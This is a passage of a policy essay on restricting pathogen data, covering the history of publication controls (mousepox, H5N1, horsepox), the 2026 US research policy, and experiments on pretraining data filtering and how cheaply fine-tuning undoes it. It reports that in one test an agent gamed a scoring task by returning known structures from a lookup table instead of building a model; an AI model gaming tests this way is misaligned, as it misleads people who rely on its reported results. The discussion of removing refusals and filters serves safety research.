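The harm to public debate is even harder to measure. Wellerstein (2012), in *A tale of openness and secrecy*, describes nine young physicists who wrote a manuscript to show that scientific secrecy was futile. The manuscript became a test of what people could openly discuss. Even the congressional committee responsible for atomic energy was rebuffed when it asked about the size of the weapons stockpile, according to the Los Angeles Review of Books' *To the Grave*. Wellerstein's history of nuclear secrecy focuses on the organizations that ran it. A reviewer in a roundtable published by RJISSF, a forum on international security, notes that other scholars have put more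 emphasis on spying, censorship and the suppression of information about how nuclear accidents harmed people and the environment. On that view, a history focused on the organizations may understate the harm that secrecy did to people.

Wellerstein told Grace that the scientists who began nuclear secrecy thought it would be temporary, and that even military planners expected most of it to end shortly after the war. Anyone drafting a law to restrict pathogen data should probably assume that the restrictions will outlive the reasons for them unless the law sets an end date.

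### From bomb designs to training data

The biggest difference between a bomb design and a training dataset is how easily each can be copied. The spies at Los Alamos needed couriers to carry their information to Soviet agents, and Soviet engineers had to build an entire industry before they could use it. Someone with access to a file of virus measurements could copy it in minutes, and the copy would be as good as the original for training a model.

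Training a model on a dataset also requires no material as hard to obtain as enriched uranium. Mark and Scher's comparison of computer chips to fissile material is partly apt for the largest models, which need huge numbers of chips, but much less so for fine-tuning an existing biological model on rented computers. If a pathogen dataset leaked, governments would have little chance of stopping people from training on it.

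Tacit knowledge would offer less protection at this stage as well. A table of measurements is already explicit, so a developer can use it without the skills of the laboratory that produced it. Training a model also takes skill, but much of that skill is now built into software anyone can download. Dennis describes the same change in biology. A common method of copying DNA once depended on a technician with "golden hands", but laboratories now buy a machine for it.

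Turning the model's output into a virus still takes materials and laboratory skill. A leaked dataset would therefore be less dangerous than a stockpile of plutonium, but it would permanently remove one obstacle to a weapon.

In one respect, pathogen data are a better candidate for control than bomb designs were. Dobson and Selden could work out a design in a library because the physics was the same for everyone and much of it was in print. But if Bloomfield and colleagues are right that models cannot predict from sequences alone how a newly made variant of a virus behaves, someone has to run the experiment to find out. Until they are published, such data are closer to enriched uranium than to a bomb design, because few people can produce them and an outsider has to get them from someone who has.

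In 1940, Breit's committee let scientists keep credit for discoveries they could not yet publish. A pathogen-data board could do the same by registering the date of each restricted dataset. Registration would make it easier for scientists to comply, but it would not stop a laboratory abroad from publishing anyway, as Joliot's did in 1939.

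## Did controls on life-science publication work?

Since 2001 the United States has tried to limit hazardous life-science publication mainly through advice from expert panels, conditions on federal grants and journal policies. Biologists have never worked under a born-secret law. According to the National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017), the government generally promotes the spread of basic research and manages it only where it has authority. In biology, that authority mostly covers research the government funds.

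Controls on life-science publication are the closest precedent for keeping pathogen data away from AI developers, since anything a journal prints can end up in a training corpus. Their success is hard to judge because the public hears about disputed papers but not about those that worried scientists never wrote. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) mentions stories of researchers who threw out their virus stocks after an alarming result and published nothing. The known cases may therefore make voluntary restraint look less effective than it was.

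### Mousepox, milk and the 1918 flu

In 2001, Australian researchers looking for a way to control mouse populations reported that an altered mousepox virus killed even vaccinated mice. Mousepox is related to smallpox, so readers feared that someone could make a vaccine-resistant smallpox virus. The paper appeared in full. According to Lewis and colleagues, the Australian government thought publication was safer, largely because another group might otherwise make a similar change to a contagious virus without realizing the danger.

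Experts still disagreed about the paper years later. Some saw it only as a danger to society. Others credited it with prompting work on smallpox drugs, because it showed that a vaccine alone might not be enough. Another group at the same institution said the result had been predictable, so nobody should have done the experiment.

The September 11 attacks took place later that year, followed by the anthrax letters, which killed five people. Congress responded with new laws, and journal editors worried that controls on publishing might follow. In February 2003 a group of editors and scientists, including the editors of *Science* and *Nature*, issued a joint statement. They accepted that an editor might occasionally conclude that a paper's potential harm outweighed its benefit to society, and that the journal should then change or reject the paper. They left each journal to decide which papers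 were too harmful to publish unchanged.

A National Academies committee soon proposed more systematic oversight. According to the Online Ethics Center's summary, *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, the committee's report listed seven types of experiment that should need approval from the biosafety committees already working at some 400 American institutions. In 2004 the government created the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts. The board could recommend that a journal change or withhold a paper, but could not legally require it to.

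Two papers tested these arrangements in 2005. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* was about to publish one of them, a mathematical model of a terrorist attack on the American milk supply, when the Department of Health and Human Services asked it not to. The journal held the paper for about a month while officials met the Academy's leaders, and then printed it in full. The leaders had concluded that the important facts were already public and that the analysis would help people protect the milk supply.

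That October, *Science* and *Nature* published papers on the virus that caused the 1918 influenza pandemic, including one on its reconstruction. Health officials asked the NSABB for a review only days beforehand. The board voted unanimously for publication, and neither journal withheld any of the science. The authors added a short passage about the work's value and the safety precautions.

### The bird flu papers

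H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person. In 2011 two teams separately produced versions that could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers commonly use to model transmission between people. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands led one team, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who had laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, led the other. *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity* notes that the US government had funded both. Fouchier described his result at a conference in Malta in September 2011, before any official review. He submitted his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka submitted his to *Nature*.

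The government asked the NSABB for advice. In December 2011 the board voted unanimously against publishing either paper in full, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*. It did so mainly because it thought the benefits to science and public health did not justify the security risk. The board asked the journals to publish the papers without "certain details that could enable the direct misuse of the research", as Epstein (2025) recounts in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*.

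According to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*, the board's chair explained that people with a legitimate need to know should still be able to get these details. This resembles the controlled access that Bloomfield and colleagues now propose for pathogen data. But no system for vetting readers existed, and the government still did not have one ready when the board met again.

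In January 2012 the lead scientists and 37 colleagues agreed to pause this kind of research for 60 days, and they later extended the pause to a year. In March the NSABB considered revised manuscripts and reversed itself, voting unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and 12 to 6 to do the same with Fouchier's. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. All the disputed details were now in print, about six months after the board's request.

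Fouchier's paper also faced the only legally binding control in any of these cases. The Dutch government decided that sending the manuscript to *Science* was an export of sensitive technology under European Union rules and required a licence. Fouchier applied under protest, and the government granted the licence in April 2012. Erasmus Medical Center then went to court, arguing that it had not needed one. In September 2013 a district court sided with the government, rejecting the argument that the paper was exempt as basic research. In July 2015 an appeals court in Amsterdam set that ruling aside on procedural grounds, without deciding whether a Dutch scientist needs a licence to publish such work.

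The licence shows that a democratic government can apply export law to a biology paper, but it provides little evidence about whether doing so improves security. The Dutch authorities reviewed the manuscript and approved it. In the United States, the paper probably would not have needed a licence, because the export rules exempt unclassified information that a scientist submits for publication.

The delay may even have done some harm. Lewis and colleagues warn that a late, public argument about secrecy draws attention to the information and shows bad actors which approaches experts consider most dangerous. By early 2012, newspapers around the world had reported that two laboratories had made bird flu more contagious, and anyone interested knew which journals to watch.

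### A toxin sequence and a horsepox virus

In 2013 scientists in California reported a new type of botulinum toxin, the poison that causes botulism, and called it type H. They believed that no existing antitoxin worked against it. PRI (2016) reports that the scientists and public health officials therefore decided not to publish its genetic sequence. The journal agreed to publish the work without the sequence, and nobody had ordered the scientists to withhold it.

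This is the clearest example of withholding that worked as planned. The sequence stayed out of public databases for about a year, until government scientists published the strain's genome in late 2014. But few laboratories could work on a treatment in the meantime. When other laboratories obtained the strain and tested it, they found that the sequence was less unusual than the first papers had suggested and that existing antitoxins worked, contradicting both of the original claims. Lewis and colleagues conclude that too much caution about hazardous information can make it harder to assess the hazard. They also quote a commentary that suggests another motive for secrecy and calls it unethical to hold back rival researchers for "personal, professional, or commercial motives".

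Lewis and colleagues also argue that the toxin was less dangerous than the mousepox result. Even states have struggled to spread lethal toxins over a wide area, so the worst case was probably a new weapon of terror rather than a global catastrophe. A vaccine-resistant smallpox could threaten civilization. Yet the mousepox paper appeared immediately and in full, while the toxin sequence was the only information in these cases that scientists withheld for as long as a year.

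Nothing was withheld in the horsepox case. *Horsepox* (Coyne 2018) introduces a debate about a Canadian team that built the virus from synthetic DNA, although nobody had detected it in the wild since the mid-1980s. Horsepox is another relative of smallpox, and critics feared that the work would make smallpox easier to re-create. News of the experiment came out in 2017, and *PLOS ONE* published the paper in early 2018. An American drug company had paid for the research, as *Grand challenge in biosafety and biosecurity* points out, so no US grant condition applied.

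### From papers to proposals

The government funded the H5N1 work, but the results were ready to publish before officials fully knew about them, according to *A Holistic Assessment of the Risks and Benefits*. The obvious remedy was to review projects before they began. The White House issued a policy for this on March 29, 2012, while the dispute continued, as Holtcamp (2012) reports in *One Study, Two Paths*.

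The 2012 policy covered dual-use research of concern, which is life-science research that can reasonably be expected to yield knowledge directly usable for serious harm. Epstein explains that a funding agency checked whether a proposal involved any of 15 listed pathogens and toxins, and whether it was likely to have any of seven effects, such as making the agent more harmful or more contagious. If both were true and the project met the general definition, the agency weighed its risks and benefits and reviewed a plan to reduce the risks. If the plan was not good enough, the agency could ask the scientists to redact their results voluntarily, classify the research, or refuse to fund it. A second policy, in 2014, made universities and other institutions responsible for overseeing such research.

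Stricter rules developed for viruses that might cause a pandemic. In 2013 the Department of Health and Human Services set seven conditions for funding H5N1 experiments like Fouchier's, including that the scientists expected to share the information broadly. This was a sensible response to the events of 2012, because the government would decide whether results were fit to publish before it paid for the experiment. Experiments whose results had to stay secret could not get the money.

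The first condition was that the virus could arise in nature. Epstein calls this the "No Blue Sky" principle and considers it the most important. If a virus would never appear outside a laboratory, studying it protects nobody, and it could start an outbreak only through the research.

In 2014 federal laboratories had several accidents, including one in which staff found forgotten vials of smallpox virus. That October the White House suspended funding for certain influenza, SARS and MERS experiments until the Department of Health and Human Services adopted a broader review framework in December 2017. *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2015) observes that the debate had largely moved from deliberate misuse to laboratory safety. Controls designed to prevent accidents apply to experiments and do not necessarily restrict publication.

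The Biden administration combined the separate rules into one policy in May 2024. Epstein criticizes it for leaving out the No Blue Sky principle. The policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025, but the day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which called for its replacement and suspended federal funding for potentially dangerous gain-of-function research in the meantime.

### The rules in December 2026

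In July 2026, a policy barring federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research replaced the 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024 rules. It drops the list of pathogens, so it can apply to work on any biological agent. It keeps a list of seven possible effects of research, much like those in the 2012 policy. If a project might have one of these effects but probably won't, a single review body must examine it before an agency can fund it.

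The policy's restrictions on publication are much weaker. Journals "should consider" setting up review procedures, and editors "could consider" stricter review for some manuscripts. Researchers must describe their precautions in a cover letter only if the journal asks authors to identify such work. The U.S. government's summary says the policy is not intended to impede publication.

Two provisions could still limit publication. A project's risk-reduction plan may include controls on sharing information, such as telling journals about the research before submitting a manuscript. Institutions with federal life-science funding must also "avoid public release of information compromising national security". The policy does not explain how a university should recognize such information if nobody has classified it. A cautious university could withhold a dataset under this provision, while another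 might reasonably conclude that it covers only classified information.

The policy is in force, but much of the system for applying it may not be. One passage of the policy gives agencies 120 days to issue guidance, and another gives them 180. The first deadline passed on November 17, and the second falls in January 2027. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a July notice to grantees, kept all the projects NIH had flagged on hold until the agency set its own requirements. In late November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes, still had the policy on its watchlist and showed no NIH guidance on it. It did give firm dates in 2027 by which NIH grantees must start buying synthetic DNA from suppliers that follow a new screening policy.

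The policy's main step on AI is to set up a White House group that, as Nextgov reported, will monitor how AI and biology interact.

### Which cases the rules would have caught

The table tests the policies against the earlier papers as if the US government had funded all six projects. This separates gaps in the policies' definitions from gaps in the government's reach.

| Case | 2012 and 2014 rules | 2026 policy |
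|---|---|---|
| Mousepox | Not covered, because the virus was not on the list | Possibly covered, because there is no list |
| Milk supply model | Probably not covered | Not prohibited, because it was purely computational |
| 1918 influenza | Covered | Probably banned |
| H5N1 | Covered | Probably banned |
| Botulinum toxin H | Probably not covered, because the scientists found the toxin and did not alter it | Probably not covered, for the same reason |
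| Horsepox | Not covered, because the virus was not on the list | Probably banned as the re-creation of an extinct virus |

The earlier rules would have covered only two of the six. They relied on a list, which made them clear but also meant they missed mousepox and horsepox. The 2026 policy would cover more, but reviewers would have to decide in each case what counts as a danger to society.

Neither version would have covered the horsepox work, because a company paid for it and the scientists worked in Canada. The gap for privately funded work is large. *Grand challenge in biosafety and biosecurity* estimates that government now provides less than half of life-science funding. The 2026 policy narrows the gap slightly by requiring institutions that receive federal life-science money to report their privately funded work of this kind every year. A university that receives this money would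 have to disclose a project sponsored by a drug company, but a drug company that takes no federal money could do the same work in its own laboratory without reporting it.

President Trump's order had also set a 180-day deadline for a strategy on research without federal funding, according to PolicyRisk. More than a year later, the July policy still promised only that a working group would explore the options.

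### How well reviewers judged

For most of this period, reviewers flagged very little. Under the 2017 framework, the Department of Health and Human Services considered only a handful of proposals in the first five years. Brian Rappert discussed the subject in "Why has not there been more research of concern?", an essay in *Dual-use life science research and biosecurity in the 21st century* (Suk, Vogel and Ozin, eds., 2015). The low count alone does not show whether dangerous research is rare, scientists avoid it, or reviewers fail to recognize it.

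The number of affected projects rose sharply after the 2025 order. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the policy, puts the number of suspended projects at 40. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, and some were antibody studies with no direct connection to a pathogen. Because the order used a broader category than the 2017 framework, the increase is not evidence that earlier reviewers had missed 40 dangerous projects. The number of suspensions depends heavily on how the rule is worded and how officials interpret it.

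There are few direct tests of whether two reviewers would agree about the same paper, but the H5N1 votes offer some evidence. The board voted unanimously against publishing either paper in full, then about three months later voted unanimously for publishing one and 12–6 for publishing the other. In between, the authors had revised both papers and the board had heard more about their value for tracking dangerous strains, so the change was not necessarily inconsistent. The split is more troubling because all eighteen members had the same manuscript and briefings, yet a third of them opposed publishing it.

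Scientists outside the board were also divided. In 2014 the Cambridge Working Group wanted to curtail the creation of potential pandemic pathogens until the risks had been assessed quantitatively and objectively. A rival group, Scientists for Science, which included Fouchier and Kawaoka, replied that such assessments are hard to make accurately because the results of this research are often unexpected. It is hard to satisfy both groups, and a reviewer's verdict may depend on which one the reviewer finds more convincing.

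Under the 2026 policy, the lead scientist makes the first judgment and must state in writing, before applying for a grant, whether the project meets the definitions. A project "has the potential" for a prohibited outcome if experts would expect that outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood". A scientist who wrongly answers no risks losing federal funding, while one who answers yes faces a full risk assessment and a review that should take no more than 90 days "to the extent practicable". A careful scientist may decide it is easiest to study something else.

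Critics expect this. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins, one of Lewis's co-authors, told the Chinese report's original author that the policy was meant to have a chilling effect on all research into infectious disease. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter oversight, said the policy could be too loose or too strict. The American Society for Microbiology warned that the broad definitions would weaken the country's response to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

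The policy could at least produce better evidence. The review body may audit up to a quarter of the projects that scientists declare harmless each year, and it must publish an annual report on its recommendations. If it also published how often the auditors disagreed with the scientists, outsiders could begin to tell whether the definitions work.

### Voluntary, late or vague?

Few of the cases suggest that the controls failed because they were voluntary. The journals and authors waited while the NSABB reconsidered the H5N1 papers, and the California scientists withheld the toxin sequence on their own initiative. Only the milk paper appeared despite an official objection. The only binding control was the Dutch licence requirement, and an official granted the licence. A law would have made more difference for horsepox, though an American law would not have bound a laboratory in Canada.

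The timing of government review explains more of the outcome. Officials learned of the milk, 1918 and H5N1 papers when the scientists had finished the work and journals were preparing to print it. By then they could only ask for cuts, and with H5N1 the request drew attention to the result. The government had funded the H5N1 experiments, so it could easily have asked about publication years earlier. Policies since 2012 have rightly moved review to the proposal stage.

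Moving review earlier made the vague definition of dual-use research matter more, because reviewers now have to judge results that do not exist yet. Imperiale and Casadevall concluded in 2015 that the dual-use label had not clearly identified the research that needed extra scrutiny. Lewis and colleagues doubt that anyone can cleanly separate dangerous findings from harmless ones, since apparently harmless findings can help an attacker and apparently dangerous ones can lead to a defense. The scientists surveyed in the Online Ethics Center's *A Survey of Attitudes and Actions on Dual Use Research* also wanted a clearer account of which activities were of concern, although many supported oversight by the scientific community.

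The controls on publication failed mainly because they came too late, and the later controls on research have struggled mainly because the category of research they cover is vague. Making either set of controls compulsory would not have fixed those faults, though it would have covered private American laboratories.

A rule for new pathogen data could avoid the first fault by sorting data before an experiment begins, as the Biosecurity Data Levels would. Sorting by virus family and by the trait under study might also reduce the second fault. Such a rule would probably have restricted the 2001 mousepox data, because mousepox belongs to the same family as smallpox. It would have left the toxin sequence open, because the levels cover only viruses. Scientists and journals instead published the mousepox data and withheld the toxin sequence, which was the worse choice on Lewis and colleagues' account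 of the two hazards.

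## Does withholding data keep a capability out of a model?

A law that kept pathogen data away from AI developers would be justified only if models trained without the data lacked the ability it would have given them. Researchers can test this by leaving material out of a training corpus and measuring what the resulting model cannot do. In the main experiments, which cover language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and protein models with up to 3 billion, filtering usually works at first. But anyone who has the missing material can cheaply teach it to an open-weight model, and a capable enough model may be able to work out or look up what its developer left out.

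### How researchers filter data and measure the effect

Protein databases record which organism each sequence came from, so a developer can remove viruses mainly by reading the labels. Web text has no such labels. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-stage filter for finding text related to biological weapons. The first stage kept any document containing fewer than two words from a list of terms such as "pathogen". A small language model trained on labeled examples could then judge the remaining 8% or so. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing as training the final model, so the computing it requires is not a serious objection.

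It is harder to know whether a filter removes the right things. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) compared several classifiers on test documents written by a language model. The most accurate one took too much computing power to run on the whole corpus, so the researchers tried adding it as a second step after a less demanding one. The combination slightly raised the trained model's score on weapons questions instead of lowering it. The researchers suspect this happened because real documents differ too much from the artificial ones.

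To measure what a filter does, researchers train one model on the full corpus and another on the filtered corpus, keeping everything else the same. They then test both on the removed subject and on unrelated subjects. For weapons-related knowledge, a common test is WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on topics close to dangerous ones but harmless in themselves. Scores on such tests can be misleading. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions, compared with 25% for blind guessing, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone.

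Researchers measure how durable the filtering is by fine-tuning the filtered model on the missing material and recording how much compute it needs to match the unfiltered model.

### Protein models without viruses

In October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, published the most thorough test of data filtering in biological models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) examines how durable the effects of filtering are, a question that the exclusion of viral data from ESM3 and Evo 2 had left open. Leaving out viral proteins had hardly affected ESM3's performance on other proteins, but nobody had measured how durable its loss of viral skills was. Researchers had fine-tuned Evo 2 on some of the missing genomes, but they had no unfiltered version for comparison, so they could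 not tell how much of the filter's effect they had undone.

There was also some doubt about how much the Evo 2 filter had removed in the first place. Scale AI, a company that tested Evo 2 with Princeton and others, reported that harmful knowledge may persist in the model's internal layers. Wei, Siegel and Henderson describe the same work in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*.

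Maiwald and colleagues trained models from scratch using the design of ESM-2, a popular protein model that learns by filling in hidden amino acids, the units that make up a protein. They built models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, and tried several filters on the training data. The strictest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives from other organisms, which made up 4.8% of the corpus. The narrowest removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, which made up 0.11%.

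The team tested three skills: filling in missing amino acids, ranking mutations by their effect, and predicting which distant parts of a protein touch once it folds. The table shows the results for the three larger sizes, with filters that removed every viral protein.

| Model size | Ranking viral mutations (correlation with laboratory results) | Predicting contacts in viral proteins | Computing cost of restoring the ability to fill in viral sequences |
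|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | No significant change | 1.6 percentage points worse | About $1 |
| 650 million | 0.07 lower | 1.7 percentage points worse | About $15 |
| 3 billion | 0.12 lower | 2.8 percentage points worse | $47 to $79 |

Filtering hardly changed performance on non-viral proteins, and the larger filtered models became slightly better at predicting contacts in them. Filtering harmed viral skills more in larger models because large unfiltered models learn more about viruses than small ones do. From the smallest model to the largest, the filtered versions improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered versions at ranking mutations in viral proteins, but 99% as much for non-viral proteins.

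The effect of filtering varied so much between viral families that the average is a poor guide to what it would do for a particular virus. Retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for about three-quarters of the largest model's lost ability to fill in viral sequences. They were also the only family for which its ranking of mutations clearly got worse. For the influenza family, filtering made almost no difference to the rankings. A filter can only remove an ability that the model would otherwise have had, and ESM-2 is better at retroviruses than at any other viral family.

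The last column of the table matters most for policy. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored nearly all of the lost performance for less than $80 of computing, even in the largest model. This figure excludes the work of finding and preparing the sequences. Maiwald and colleagues consider that omission reasonable because most of the relevant protein data is already public.

They suggest that the cost could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. It rose roughly in proportion to model size between 650 million and 3 billion parameters. If that continued, restoring a model a hundred times larger than the biggest one they tested would cost up to about $8,000. That would deter a casual user but not a well-funded group, though the trend is weak evidence because it is based on so few model sizes.

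The team trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, and stopped at less than a third of ESM-2's usual number of training steps. The filter's effect was still growing when they stopped, so longer training would probably have made it larger. They measured how well the models predict properties of viral proteins, which is only loosely related to how much a model could help someone cause harm.

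### Language models without weapons text

O'Brien and colleagues trained several language models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Their strongest filter removed every document that a word list caught, without a second stage of filtering. This took out 8.4% of the documents in the main corpus. The models trained on filtered data scored no better than chance on the biology questions when they had to judge each possible answer without seeing the others, and their general abilities did not suffer.

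The filter was also much more durable than safeguards added after training, which usually fail within several hundred steps of fine-tuning. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. Co-author Stephen Casper said in a University of Oxford (2025) statement that the model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts".

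That now looks too strong. Maiwald and colleagues say the same result shows that up to 10,000 steps are enough to recover the lost performance, and they estimate that this would cost less than $100 if a suitable dataset were available. Both descriptions can be fair, because filtering beat the alternatives by more than a factor of ten, but the alternatives were very weak.

Filtering had a smaller effect in Anthropic's experiment. Chen and colleagues removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and trained a medium-sized model on the rest. Its accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing would score 25%, the filter removed about a third of the model's advantage over guessing. Scores on prose, code and general knowledge did not drop significantly. But the unfiltered model scored less than nine points above guessing, so the experiment offers little evidence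 about models that know the subject well. Chen and colleagues left testing whether the effect survives fine-tuning to future work.

Rathi and Radford (2026) improved the method in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* by removing individual tokens instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a safe substitute for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve the model's knowledge of the rest of biology. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was as bad at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. Removing whole documents only made it as bad as an unfiltered model trained with about one-thirtieth of the computing. Small amounts of missed text seem to matter a great deal. Rathi and Radford mention that GPT-2, an early language model, learned basic French from stray phrases in English web pages.

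Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further by adjusting the model's weights at intervals during pretraining to make it worse at predicting text on the unwanted subject, in this case medicine. A model with 1 billion parameters then needed over 20 times as much medical text to catch up as it did after filtering alone. This is a large improvement, but if it carried over to the protein models, restoring the largest one would still cost only about $1,600, up from about $80.

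Medicine is also an easier target than hazardous virology because it is a broad subject that a classifier can recognize. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviors. This is a problem for lawmakers, because a narrow restriction does the least harm to science. In the protein experiments, however, removing only some viral families from the 650-million-parameter model's training data mostly affected its abilities with those families, so a narrow rule might work better for sequence data than for text.

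Some researchers think removing knowledge is a mistake. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) proposes putting a special marker before hazardous sentences during training and teaching the model to refuse questions that call for such content. It finds that models refuse more precisely if they retain more knowledge of the hazardous subject. But Rathi and Radford found it easier to teach a model to refuse medical questions after removing medical tokens from its training corpus. These results may be compatible, because a filtered model could recognize that a whole subject was unfamiliar but was worse than an unfiltered one at telling neurology from infectious disease. Marking seems better for a model that stays on its developer's servers. In an open-weight model, the hazardous knowledge would remain in the weights, and the refusals may be easy to remove.

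Outsiders know little about what commercial developers filter. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that several leading companies mentioned filtering harmful content, but none said precisely what they had removed or how they had checked the results. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a language model released in November, lists filters for personal data and sexual content but leaves detection "for individual harms" to future training runs.

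### What a model can work out

Even a perfect filter would fail if the model could infer the missing facts from what remained. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) shows that this can happen. In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned a language model only on the distances between an unnamed city and other cities. The model could then say that the city was Paris and answer questions about it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as unsolved whether something similar happens with dangerous knowledge, and whether larger models will need increasingly extensive filtering.

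Whether withholding data works probably depends on the kind of fact, because some results can be calculated from things that many people know. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from theoretical physicists, most of which would take a world expert about a day or less. One problem repeats an earlier paper's calculation in four dimensions instead of five, and it took one of that paper's authors about a day. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50, at an average cost of under $3 each. Several of its correct answers seemed wrong at first because the experts' solutions contained errors.

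Withholding results like these would achieve very little, since a model could calculate them again. The experiment does not show that a model can do this without the underlying literature, however. GPT-6 Astra still solved 46 problems with no internet access, but Chandra and colleagues conclude that the best models have memorized large parts of published physics. To stop a model from producing the results, a developer would probably have to remove the methods as well, and with them most of what makes the model useful to physicists. Filtering out nuclear design knowledge would probably run into the same problem, because the Livermore physicists of the 1960s also worked from general physics and open publications.

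Other facts, such as the date of an armistice, depend on what happened in the world, and a model cannot work them out by reasoning. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) uses 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025 to test models trained only on historical text. Events after a model's cutoff date are generally harder for it to predict than earlier ones, although some later information may have leaked into the training text.

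Biological measurements are somewhere between these two kinds of fact. Proteins follow general rules, so some of what a model learns about one protein applies to others. To test how far this goes, Maiwald and colleagues took the largest model trained without viral proteins and fine-tuned it on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins. This closed 63% of its original gap with the unfiltered model in ranking viral mutations. On a second set of viral tests, unrelated to the fine-tuning data, it closed only 33%. Including measurements of viral proteins raised the figures to 82% and 51%.

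So harmless data can replace some of the missing viral data, but viral measurements still add a good deal. This modestly supports Bloomfield and colleagues' decision to put functional data in the upper Biosecurity Data Levels. But the unfiltered model, which was trained on all the viral sequences, also got better at ranking viral mutations after fine-tuning on non-viral measurements alone, and it still ranked them better than the filtered model did. Controlling functional data may therefore achieve less when a model has already been trained on the sequences.

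Claude's recent behavior provides a less controlled comparison. In *Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale*, Tu (2026) gave 22 language models the beginnings of 668 proteins from bacteria and archaea (another group of single-celled organisms) and asked for the next amino acid. Hardly anyone has written about these proteins, so a model could not have learned them from papers. Claude Fable 5.2 was right 54% of the time on the real sequences and 9% of the time on shuffled ones. It beat every open protein model that Tu tested. The GPT, Gemini and open-weight models did barely better on the real proteins than on the shuffled ones.

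Tu concludes that Anthropic trained its recent models on protein sequences in bulk. The evidence is persuasive, partly because Claude does better on protein families with more known sequences, as protein models do. It also suggests that general intelligence does not easily replace data. GPT-6 Astra solved more of the physics problems than Claude Opus 5.5 when both could search the web, yet it showed almost none of Opus 5.5's ability with proteins. However, Tu ran the models at their lowest thinking setting, which gave them little chance to reason.

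The finding also complicates any rule that applies only to biological models, because a general assistant now outperforms specialized open models at one of their basic tasks. Tu did not test viral proteins, so it is unknown whether Claude learned about those too.

### What a model can look up or rebuild

A model can use a fact that was withheld from its training data if it is given text containing that fact. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and models trained on filtered data answered them well when given the relevant abstract. Adding a safeguard after training made the models worse at using the abstracts, but no combination of defenses withstood both fine-tuning and access to the text. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with a search tool that retrieves such text could find the information without a model. That is less reassuring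 for a large dataset, which a person can download but can hardly use without software.

An agent might also build the software. Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues at the AI Security Institute and the research group SecureBio tested this in *ReproBAIT* (2026).

Researchers asked four AI agents to recreate three published biological tools. Each agent had 12 hours on a single graphics processor without internet access, the training data, and either the abstract or the full text of the paper describing the tool.

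| Tool | What it does | Result with the full paper | Average cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A closed-source molecular design tool | Proposes drug-like molecules | All four agents matched it or came very close | $13 |
| ProteinMPNN | Designs a sequence to fit a given protein shape | Claude Opus 5 beat it, and the other agents' best attempts reached 82% to 98% of its score | $19 |
| RFdiffusion3 | Generates new protein structures | No clear success | $31 |

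Each score covers only one function of a tool, so an agent that beats the original has probably optimized for the test rather than built a better tool overall. In one failure on RFdiffusion3, the most complex of the three tools, GPT-5.6 Sol got high scores by returning known structures from a lookup table instead of training a model. The twelve-hour limit may also have been too short, since RFdiffusion3's own published training code failed under it.

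Some of the agents' success may have come from memory. An automated check found clear or suggestive signs that they recalled details of the original in 17 of 24 attempts to reproduce ProteinMPNN, which has been public since 2022. It found few such signs for the closed-source tool, even though the agents reproduced that one most easily.

Having the full paper instead of the abstract raised the average ProteinMPNN score only from 84.5% to 92.2% of the original and made no consistent difference for the other tools. A developer who keeps the code private, or publishes only a summary of the method, may therefore gain little protection. However, the agents did not have to find or produce any data. Muthupandiyan and colleagues conclude that their results support further work on data governance, which seems right, although they did not test how agents would perform without the data.

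### Scarce data and public data

These experiments suggest that filtering works only as long as the missing data stays hard to get. The $80 figure applies only to someone who already has the sequences. If only approved users had them, an outsider would have to steal the data or repeat the experiments that produced it, and the price of computing would hardly matter.

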